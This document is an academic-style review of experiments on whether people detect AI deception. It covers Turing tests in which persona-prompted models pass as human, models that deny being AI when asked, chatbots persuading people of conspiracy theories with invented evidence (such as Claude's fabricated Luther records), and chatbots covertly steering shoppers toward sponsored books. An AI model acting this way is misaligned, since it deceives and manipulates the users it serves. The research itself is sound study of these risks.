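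People also judge some kinds of robot deception more harshly than others. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) describes a study by Andres Rosero and colleagues in which 498 participants each read one of three stories. Participants were most accepting of a care robot that told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon, because the lie spared her pain. They were less accepting of a shop robot that pretended to feel pain while moving furniture, and they disapproved most of a cleaning robot that secretly filmed a visitor. They tended to blame the robot's developers or owners for the deceptions they found unacceptable.

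These stories made the deception plain, whereas a chatbot user has to think of it. If a salesman failed to mention a cheaper laptop, the customer might wonder about his commission. If a shopping chatbot did the same, the customer could instead put the omission down to error, since many chatbots display warnings that they make mistakes. A customer who does so may check the chatbot's facts more carefully but still assume that its advice is impartial. The motive trigger is then absent, even though the customer has noticed something wrong and knows that machines can deceive.

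People can know they are talking to a chatbot without considering its purpose, but that purpose matters once they think of it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who saw a chatbot as politically biased were harder to persuade, and that one version of the treatment also slightly reduced their trust in AI chatbots generally. In an experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, and a label saying so made no difference. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions to persuade them roughly halved its effect.

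### How far the presumption of honesty carries over

On most topics researchers have tested, a source that people know is a machine changes their beliefs about as much as a human source does, as the "computers are social actors" view would predict. But people could suspect the machine's motives and still find its evidence convincing, so this does not prove that they presume it is honest. *Just the Facts* (2026) asked people why an AI had weakened their belief in a conspiracy theory. They overwhelmingly mentioned its facts, evidence and logic, and rarely its trustworthiness. People who presumed the AI was honest would have little reason to mention its trustworthiness, but people who judged its arguments on their merits could have given the same answers.

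The machine heuristic is the weakest general explanation, because participants rated the AI less objective or neutral than a human in both health experiments that measured this. It may still describe some people. Among Ballot and colleagues' participants who knew they were talking to an AI, those who thought more highly of machines changed their beliefs more. *AI Claims Authority* (Chen, Dai and Mou, 2026) found that an AI lost credibility when it appealed to authority instead of evidence, but lost less among people who held the heuristic strongly.

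Truth-default theory explains well the cases where people rate an AI as less trustworthy but still act on what it tells them, because a low opinion may have no effect unless it comes to mind at the time. Participants in Ballot and colleagues' study saw the AI as less neutral and believed it less. This result is easier to explain under ALIED, Street's theory that people rely on what they expect of a source when the message itself gives them little evidence of whether it is true. Levine could reply that the AI label triggered suspicion because the topic was sensitive, but Street objects to this kind of after-the-fact explanation.

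Nahar and colleagues' experiment also poses a problem for ALIED. Readers without a label could recognise many of the flaws, so the comments contained usable evidence, yet a human label led people to overlook it. If this leniency reflects a presumption of good faith, people extended it to human authors more than to machines. But the leniency concerned the quality of reasoning, not honesty. On honesty, the evidence favours truth-default theory over the machine heuristic. It does not decide between truth-default theory and ALIED, because none of these experiments recorded whether people thought of deception before the researchers asked about the source.

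## When the machine is undisclosed or only suspected

People often aren't told what they are talking to. A stranger on a dating app or a support agent called Sam may be a person, a chatbot, or a person pasting in a chatbot's replies. Someone who doubts such a partner may doubt that it is a person or that what it says is true.

### Two separate doubts

People who know they are dealing with a machine may still struggle to tell whether it is deceiving them. The festival visitors who played Candussio and colleagues' detective game knew that both agents were machines, yet they picked out the deceptive one only slightly more often than chance. Recognising a machine does not necessarily lead people to reject its advice either. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay people could tell a language model from a lawyer but still favoured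 the model's advice.

A partner can also be human and dishonest. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Workers there, many of them trafficked, befriend strangers online for weeks before their managers steer the victims into fake cryptocurrency investments. A victim who asked whether the affectionate stranger was a bot could have received an honest "no" and still lost their savings. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily in this work, for example by pasting in a victim's messages and copying back the reply it drafted. A victim may therefore be in contact with a person but read mostly machine-written text.

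The two doubts are connected when a chatbot claims to be human. If it is following instructions to say so, it is deceiving the user, and a user who finds out has good reason to question its other statements. But the discovery does not show which of them are false.

### How well people recognise a machine in conversation

In the standard test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 students in San Diego and 158 online workers, who took turns as judge and as the human contestant. The judge chatted with both contestants on a split screen for up to five minutes, typically exchanging about eight messages with each. Some models received little more than an instruction to convince the judge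 that they were human. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later repeated the test with 205 online workers and a limit of 15 minutes.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, partly because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In their test, 36 people sent questions to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and compared the answers. The researchers had asked the model to write its own instructions for passing as human. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's original description more closely. It set no time limit and excluded students and staff from computer science and philosophy.

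| Test | Machine | Time allowed | Games in which the judge took the machine for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| | GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| | LLaMa 3.1, persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| | GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| | LLaMa 3.1, persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
| | GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | No limit | 44% (8% undecided) |
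| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No limit | 3% |

When GPT-4.5 had a persona, judges were right in only 27 per cent of games, whereas they would have been right half the time by guessing. The formula for a choice between two options gives a d′ of about −0.87. The judges evidently noticed differences between the person and the machine but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

Temtsin and colleagues' judges were wrong about GPT-4-Turbo in only one of 37 games, and the researchers suspect that other models passed because of short time limits. Jones and Bergen's results slightly support this. Online workers mistook LLaMa with a persona for the human in 65 per cent of five-minute games and 56 per cent of 15-minute games, though that drop could be chance. But the Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, and their judges did no better than guessing. GPT-4-Turbo is also older than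 the models that passed, which may matter more than the time limit. The Finnish test was small, though, its judges asked only about five questions each, and the software told the model how long the human's answer was, which removed one possible clue.

People still detect machines more often in speech than in text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that listen and reply aloud, and listeners judged each of them human less than half the time. They judged conversations between people to be human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. Listeners who knew AI well were more accurate than those who knew it least (78.8 compared with 64.2 per cent). In Jones and Bergen's text conversations, by contrast, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference.

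All these judges knew they might be dealing with a machine, so these experiments, like those on lie detection, are a poor guide to how often people become suspicious unprompted.

### Why the usual cues mislead

People have long had firm but unreliable ideas about how machines write. According to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman reported in 2023 that more than 4,600 people across six experiments could not reliably tell which professional, hospitality and dating profiles AI had written. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) lists wordiness and grammatical errors among the false cues people use to identify AI writing.

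More recent judges, talking to newer models, still rely on style. In Jones and Bergen's test, 27 per cent of the reasons judges gave concerned language, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. In Finland, judges treated colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 of their 178 judgements. They were right in two of these, wrong in 15 and undecided in six.

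Segersven and Henttonen point out that style is usually the best clue when someone imitates a member of another group, because outsiders struggle with local speech. Language models don't have this difficulty. ChatGPT was instructed to use everyday expressions and incomplete sentences and to avoid writing too perfectly, while the real participants often wrote more formally. A stylistic cue works only as long as the machine cannot copy it, and anyone who knows what people look for can instruct the machine to do so.

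Other approaches worked somewhat better. Finnish judges who relied on what they knew of language models' limits were right more often than wrong, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Jones and Bergen's most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried commands, such as telling the contestant to ignore its previous instructions. Few people did this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. The two tests gave different results for personal questions. Judgements based on memories, feelings and tastes were slightly more accurate than chance in Finland, but asking about human experiences was among the least effective strategies in San Diego and online.

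Judges asked contestants outright whether they were human in 19 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games. Asking helps only if the machine discloses that it is an AI. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, the researchers instructed three commercial models to play a human character, then asked each model five versions of the question, 20 times per version. Some versions appealed to ethics or to the user's discomfort. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 answers.

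### What suspicion of AI does

People who cannot tell which text is machine-written will often suspect the wrong writer. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments with profiles of Airbnb hosts. Participants who believed that humans had written some profiles and AI had written others trusted hosts less if the profile was labeled as AI-written or they suspected that it was. Jakesch and colleagues named this the "replicant effect", after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. The effect appeared only when participants expected a mixture. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), participants who thought AI had written all the profiles trusted the hosts about as much as those who thought humans had written them all.

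In at least one of the experiments, people had written every profile, so all the distrust fell on hosts who had written their own. The effect is therefore a change in response bias, with no sign that suspicion improves discernment.

When other hosts do their own writing, one who leaves it to AI may lose trust by seeming to care less about guests, even if every word about the flat is accurate. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) supports this reading. It used imagined messages that either apologised or blamed someone, and people took those labelled as AI-assisted to reveal less about the sender's moral character. Unlike a check-in time, an apology loses much of its value if the sender did not find the words.

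In three experiments by Kadoma and colleagues, participants read unlabeled press releases by fictional freelance writers and said whether they suspected AI use. When they did, they rated the writing lower and said they would be less likely to hire the writer. The researchers measured suspicion rather than assigning it, so some participants may have suspected AI because they disliked the text. There was also some evidence that participants suspected men more than women and apparent foreigners more than apparent Americans, although suspicion did not lower the ratings of one group more than another. To the extent that a name or photograph prompts suspicion, that suspicion is not based on the text.

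Later research has found similar losses of trust in chats, online dating and email, but the effect does not extend to everything people read. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* cites a larger experiment from 2024 that put AI labels on both AI-generated misinformation and human-written content. The labels had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found the content. The difference may arise because Airbnb guests depend on the host, whereas readers of a news item may care little about who wrote it, but no one seems to have tested this explanation.

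### When the machine passes as a person

Some experiments have gone further and let people form a relationship with an undisclosed machine. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, used "Fast Friends", a procedure in which two strangers answer increasingly personal questions. In the first study, 322 German students thought they were chatting live with another student, but they were reading answers prepared in advance, about half of them from Google's PaLM 2 model playing fictional students and the rest from six real students. The researchers excluded only six of their 359 recruits for doubting that the conversation was live.

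Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles. After personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory, they felt closer to the AI than to the humans (4.48 compared with 3.85). After small talk the humans scored higher, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who wrote this way. The memories in the AI's answers were invented, and it had nothing to lose by sharing them, unlike the real students who confided in a stranger.

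In a second study, researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI. These participants felt less close to their partner (3.72, compared with 4.17 for those told it was human) and wrote shorter answers, whether a human or an AI had written the replies. The test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not statistically significant, although the paper's title says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The researchers had also planned to measure trust with a money game, but nearly half of the participants sent their partner the maximum, which left too little variation to compare the groups. The experiments therefore show that an undisclosed machine can make people feel close to it, but not that people believe it more.

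A much smaller study suggests that how a chatbot is introduced matters even to people who do not believe the introduction. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 22 adults talked twice to the same chatbot, which was introduced once as "Chatbot D12" and once as a human research assistant called Sam. Most suspected that both were chatbots. They still wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, but did not rate Sam as significantly more trustworthy.

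The romance-scam experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* measured compliance with a request as well as ratings. On the seventh day of chatting, the AI and the human partner each tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for a scammer's investment platform. Of the 22 participants, about ten (46 per cent) complied with the AI and about four (18 per cent) with the human. The comparison is imperfect because the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, each with a different pretext. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training who chatted as part of their job. They probably tried less hard than a scammer who faces violence for missing a quota.

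The conversations are more informative about suspicion. One participant asked whether the partner was an AI because its answers were so kind and caring. The AI replied that it was typing between work projects, and the participant came to believe it was a programmer who missed his parents. When the AI forgot a participant's name, the participant accepted its apology for being forgetful. Suspicion faded much as Levine's theory predicts, although it was correct.

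These participants had at least agreed to be in a study. In 2025 it emerged that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Such an experiment could show how often people become suspicious when nothing prompts them. But after protests from the forum's moderators and users, the researchers decided not to publish their results, so the experiment offers little reliable evidence.

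### Whether people believe a suspected machine less

People tend to have less trust in a writer they suspect of using AI than in one they believe wrote without help. This is the most consistent finding, but it more often concerns the writer's character or skill than the truth of a claim.

The evidence is mixed on whether people trust a suspected machine more or less than a known one. In the Airbnb experiments, AI-written profiles lost trust only when people thought some of the others were human-written, so people can trust a known machine more than one that might be mixed in with humans. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust whether or not people already suspected it. If so, confirming that a writer used AI lowers trust further than suspicion alone. Sam, a suspected machine, and Chatbot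 D12, a known one, received similar trust ratings.

None of these experiments compared a known human, a known machine and a suspected machine giving the same information. Ballot and colleagues' study of a COVID-19 conspiracy theory came close, but the researchers excluded the people who doubted the human label. Those people's change in belief would have given a first indication of the effect of suspicion. A proper test would randomly assign people to a partner they are told is human, is a machine or could be either, and have each partner make both true and false claims, to measure discernment as well as belief.

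## When a chatbot argues for something false

Vigilance theorists hold that people check what they hear against what they know. If so, a chatbot should persuade fewer people when it argues for something false than when it argues for something true. Researchers call this difference a truth advantage. It could arise because listeners notice errors, or because true claims usually have more evidence behind them, although a speaker who is free to invent evidence can choose whatever sounds most convincing. Truth-default theory gives little reason to expect a large advantage, because a listener who never considers deception will reject a false claim only if it conflicts with something they know.

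### Whether false claims change fewer minds

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model then argued for the theory with about half of them and against it with the rest. Choosing unsure participants made the comparison fair, because their confidence could rise or fall. A fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true.

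The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the instructions let it invent evidence. Confidence in the theory rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. In the second experiment, which used ordinary GPT-4o, confidence rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant in either experiment. Even at the ends of the confidence intervals most favourable to the truth, arguing against the theory would have shifted confidence by less than four points more than arguing for it. Very large changes were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of participants moved by 40 points or more when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

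In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten questions with two options each and paid them more for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

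| Persuader | Correct answers when steered towards the truth | Correct answers when steered towards the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one, and its lead was larger when it argued for the wrong one. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more effectively than the humans had, but it was not reliably better at steering them towards the truth.

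Whether Claude's results show a truth advantage depends on the measure. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for a falsehood, so falsehood looks slightly stronger. But people working alone got only 30 per cent of answers wrong, so there were far fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to overturn. Claude corrected a net 41 per cent or so of the wrong answers and overturned a net 22 per cent or so of the right ones, which makes truth look much stronger.

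People's prior knowledge could explain the discrepancy. Suppose every wrong answer was a guess. With two options, about as many guesses would be right as wrong, so out of 100 answers, roughly 30 would be wrong guesses, 30 would be right guesses and 40 would come from people who knew the answer. If those who knew the answer kept to it, Claude changed about 12 of the 30 wrong guesses by arguing for the truth and 15 of the 30 right guesses by arguing for a falsehood. This model is rough, since some people surely held wrong beliefs firmly, but it shows that the apparent advantage of truth could come entirely from listeners who knew the answer.

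A similar problem affects a finding that false explanations persuade better than honest ones. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. Some saw only this label, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. To produce an honest explanation, the researchers gave the model the headline and had it complete whichever of "This is true because" and "This is false because" was correct. To produce a false one, they had it complete the incorrect phrase.

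Deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues did not preregister this comparison, which measures how far ratings moved in either direction. Someone who gives a true headline 4 out of 5 can rise by only one point if the AI confirms it but fall by three if the AI denies it. If participants' initial ratings were mostly on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations could move them further than honest ones could.

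The comparison with verdicts given without explanations is more reliable. Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The explanations therefore made the false verdicts more believable, although they could have given readers grounds to doubt them.

### How a false explanation survives a check

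In one conversation that Liu and colleagues published, a quiz taker had to decide whether Luther was the first name of the man who began the Reformation in Germany. The correct answer is "false", since his name was Martin Luther, but Claude had instructions to argue for "true". Claude told the quiz taker that Luther was his first name and Martin a middle name, and that early monastery records called him Luther Martin. When the quiz taker asked which records these were, Claude cited the register of the Augustinian monastery in Erfurt, which supposedly listed him as "Brother Luther", and early letters signed just "Luther". It added that most people don't know the name Martin came later.

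The quiz taker did much of what a vigilant listener should do when they asked for evidence for a claim that conflicts with a very familiar name. But Claude had already explained the conflict away in its first reply by saying that the familiar order of the names came later, so remembering "Martin Luther" no longer counted against the claim. The details also fit what a listener might know, because Luther did live in a monastery in Erfurt. Nobody can consult the monastery's register during a short chat, and the rules of the quiz forbade web searches.

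The quiz taker could still have checked whether the letters, if they existed, would prove the claim. They would not, because a man whose surname was Luther might also sign his letters "Luther". Noticing this requires asking whether the same evidence would exist if the claim were false, which is harder than asking whether the claim sounds plausible. The paper does not report which answer the quiz taker chose.

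A human persuader arguing for the same answer was much less resourceful and, when asked whether Luther was the first or last name, just replied "first". Claude wrote an average of 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, and used more emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "completely". In an exploratory analysis, these words statistically accounted for part of Claude's advantage, although they may just accompany other features of its style. People may also hesitate to invent documents when someone asks for proof. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, point out that a language model does not face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that discourage people from lying, so it can keep defending a weak position under pressure.

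A listener can spot some faults in an argument without knowing anything about the subject. Danry and colleagues distinguished logically valid explanations, which would prove the verdict on a headline if they were true, from invalid ones, which would not. Participants believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation supporting it was invalid. Invalid logic did not reliably weaken deceptive explanations that attacked true headlines. Checking the logic also doesn't protect a listener from a valid argument based on invented facts.

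When given deceptive explanations, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable believed false headlines slightly more than other participants did. Danry and colleagues asked people to rate their own knowledge and did not test it, so this result does not show that knowledge makes people easier to deceive. People who overestimate what they know may be more confident when they judge that an explanation makes sense.

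### Whether the falsehoods do the persuading

An argument can reach a false conclusion from mostly true statements, or support a reasonable opinion with many false ones. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) assessed the accuracy of 466,769 individual claims that 19 models made in conversations about political issues. The study's three experiments included 76,977 British adults.

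The models persuaded people most when they made many checkable claims. Telling them to use facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling them to be persuasive, but it could make them less accurate. With a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Accuracy could still improve without a detectable change in persuasiveness, as it did by 4.9 points when the researchers trained models to imitate earlier successful conversations.

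False claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that persuasion increased with the number of inaccurate ones. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The findings suggest that listeners responded to the amount of apparent evidence and were poor at telling which parts were wrong.

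In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues instead instructed ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. Arguing for a theory now raised confidence in it by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered confidence by 11.0. The true side's clear advantage came from changes in the model's arguments, not from better judgement by listeners. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to do so and often argued against the theory instead. Those conversations lowered confidence by 14.4 points.

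When the model did argue for the theory as instructed, it kept 64 per cent of its earlier effect. In comparable conversations, the truth advantage was about 3 points and barely statistically significant. The model could still mislead by choosing and arranging true facts. This result is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' findings if most political opinions have many true facts to support them and most conspiracy theories have fewer.

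The fourth experiment compared four newer models with their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence.

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Its supporting claims rated false | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

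Gemini and Grok made false claims about twice as often as Claude but did not change more minds. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. Most of the difference between GPT-5.2 and the others therefore came from which side each model argued. This kind of protection depends on the developer and does not require users to become more suspicious.

### Trust, correction and sharing

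In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, participants trusted AI more after talking to the model, even when it misled them. Their trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after it argued for the conspiracy theory and by 0.37 after it argued against it. They also found the misleading version more informative and collaborative, and its arguments stronger. One reason may be that they already thought the theory had some merit, so the debunking version had to contradict them. These preferences are less certain than the effects on belief, because the paper also reports higher ratings for the debunking version when all four experiments are pooled.

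Trusting AI more went with larger changes of belief whichever side the model argued. Lower trust might therefore change response bias without improving discernment.

The false beliefs were easy to correct. In the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI might have used false information, and had a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims. Their confidence in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. Few users would get such help, which came immediately and from an AI that could see both the earlier conversation and the instructions to mislead.

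The advantage of truth over falsehood was clearest in what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to publish it. After the models argued against a theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22.2. After the models argued for a theory, the share willing to publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, but neither rise was quite statistically significant.

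People who privately found a theory more likely were not nearly as willing to promote it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because false posts can damage their reputation. The new beliefs may also have been too tentative to post about.

### Whether the experiments exaggerate

Participants had agreed to take part in research and may have expected that nothing in it could really harm them. But Costello and colleagues told participants in the consent form that the information might not be accurate, and Liu and colleagues' quiz takers knew their partner might be unhelpful. Ordinary chatbot users seldom see a notice so specific to their conversation. If these notices had any effect, they should have made participants warier than usual.

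Some participants may only have reported the opinion they thought the researchers wanted. This is unlikely to fully explain the results, since in Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o about politics remained a month later. However, that follow-up measured political opinions, and no comparable figure exists for the false beliefs in the other experiments, which the researchers corrected or explained soon afterwards.

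A better objection is that the stakes were low. Claude misled quiz takers even though they were paid for correct answers, but getting Luther's first name wrong has no serious consequences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people have fewer reasons to hold on to a belief in a quiz than in ordinary life. That would make them easier to persuade of both truths and falsehoods, so it would not by itself hide a truth advantage. Higher stakes could create one by leading people to look things up, which the quiz did not allow.

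Costello and colleagues selected unsure participants, which let them compare the two directions fairly but excluded the people most likely to recognise a false argument. This selection matters most for the size of the truth advantage. Liu and colleagues did not select people this way, and most of their quiz takers resisted the wrong answers.

### When truth helps

Knowledge of the particular point seems to matter more than a general habit of caution. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people were more easily persuaded of true answers than false ones on the first question they discussed, which was one they felt sure about. On that question, 84 per cent accepted a true answer they had rejected, while 57 per cent accepted a false one. The study found no such gap on questions where people were unsure. Confidence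 alone cannot explain the gap, because people who started out right and people who started out wrong were both confident. Those who were right presumably had better reasons to draw on.

When users don't know the subject, a true argument has an advantage over a false one if the false one has a gap in its logic, if a reliable source rebuts it, or if the model refuses to make it. Without outside help, a user in a private conversation can look only for the gap in logic. In ordinary conversations, a false answer may persuade these users about as well as a true one.

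## When a chatbot has a hidden goal

A chatbot can mislead people without inventing evidence. Costello and colleagues found that a model told to use only accurate arguments could still raise belief in conspiracy theories, partly by choosing which facts to present. A company can use the same method to steer customers towards a goal they don't know about.

### Misleading without a false sentence

Suppose a shop earns most on laptop A, but laptop B would suit a particular customer better, and both have strengths and weaknesses. An assistant instructed to sell A describes its fast processor and bright screen enthusiastically and in detail, then mentions B in a single line and adds that some buyers find its keyboard cramped. All of this is true, but the customer presumes that the assistant has left out nothing important. The customer therefore wrongly concludes that A has no drawbacks worth mentioning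 and that B has little to recommend it, although the assistant said neither.

A customer who checks each sentence will find it correct, and the answer contradicts neither itself nor anything the customer is likely to know. The customer also can't see the assistant's motive. To catch the assistant, the customer would have to compare the descriptions and notice that only those of the other laptops include warnings.

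### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this works when people choose something real. In two experiments, 2,012 Americans who read e-books each picked one of 5,495 Kindle titles, believing they would receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

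Software randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to be sponsored, so on average they were no better or worse than the others. Someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. The search page and one version of the chatbot simply listed sponsored books first. In the other three versions, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose them. In one of these, people saw an advance warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted product. In another, the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing.

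Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes named the products they thought the system had favoured.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any steering | Share of named products that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, listed first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
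| Chatbot, listed first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The detection score combines the two columns before it, by giving zero to anyone who noticed nothing.

Replacing a search page with a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. The five models did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues recruited participants for the labelled and concealed versions two weeks after finishing the first experiment, so comparing those versions with the plain persuasive chatbot is slightly less reliable than comparing conditions within each experiment.

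The chatbots promoted sponsored books in large part by playing down the alternatives. They added caveats or warnings to other books far more often than to sponsored ones (by 55 percentage points), and more often gave the others only a flat, minimal description (by 42 points). They also wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot used more caveats and minimal descriptions. The researchers did not vary these tactics experimentally, so the link may not be causal.

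Outright false claims in favour of a book were rare, and only about 3 points more common for sponsored books than for others. Plausible claims that went beyond the catalogue, for example about a book's critical reception, were 43 points more common for sponsored books. Some of these may have been false, so the chatbots did not rely entirely on selection and emphasis. Participants could not have disproved such claims from anything on the screen, and the researchers had asked them not to search the web.

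Chatbots persuaded fewer people when they were instructed to hide their intent. They tailored their praise to the reader less often and described the other books more fully. They still outperformed the chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, by 13.8 points, and the share of people who noticed any steering was not significantly higher. A company worried about its reputation might accept weaker persuasion to make its steering harder to notice.

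After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant differences between the versions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots genuinely convinced people. They may be right, but most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so the choice may have been too insensitive a test to show whether a book suited them poorly. When people learned which books were sponsored and could choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasive versions. With the search page it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

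### Not noticing, or not being able to tell

People may have missed the steering because they didn't consider that the chatbot might have an agenda, as truth-default theory predicts. Or they may have wondered whether it had one but been unable to tell, like most of the festival visitors who tried to pick out a lying agent.

When people who suspected the persuasive chatbot named the products they thought it favoured, 80 per cent of their answers were right, compared with about 20 per cent expected from random guessing. Poor discernment therefore can't be the whole explanation. The chatbot's favouritism left signs that a suspicious person could use, but 78 per cent of participants reported no steering at all. This fits the idea that, by default, most people never look for such signs.

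Of the people who used the chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally, 10.7 per cent still reported steering. Using this as a rough false-alarm rate, and the 22.3 per cent who noticed the persuasive chatbot as the hit rate, gives a discernment (d′) of about 0.48 and a response bias (c) of about 1.0. The average participant in a lie-detection study has a d′ of 0.20 and a c of 0.18, so these readers were somewhat better at telling the two chatbots apart than that participant is at telling lies from truths, but far more reluctant to report anything wrong. For the concealed version, d′ falls to about 0.19, so the weakness of the clues seems to have mattered there as well as a lack of suspicion.

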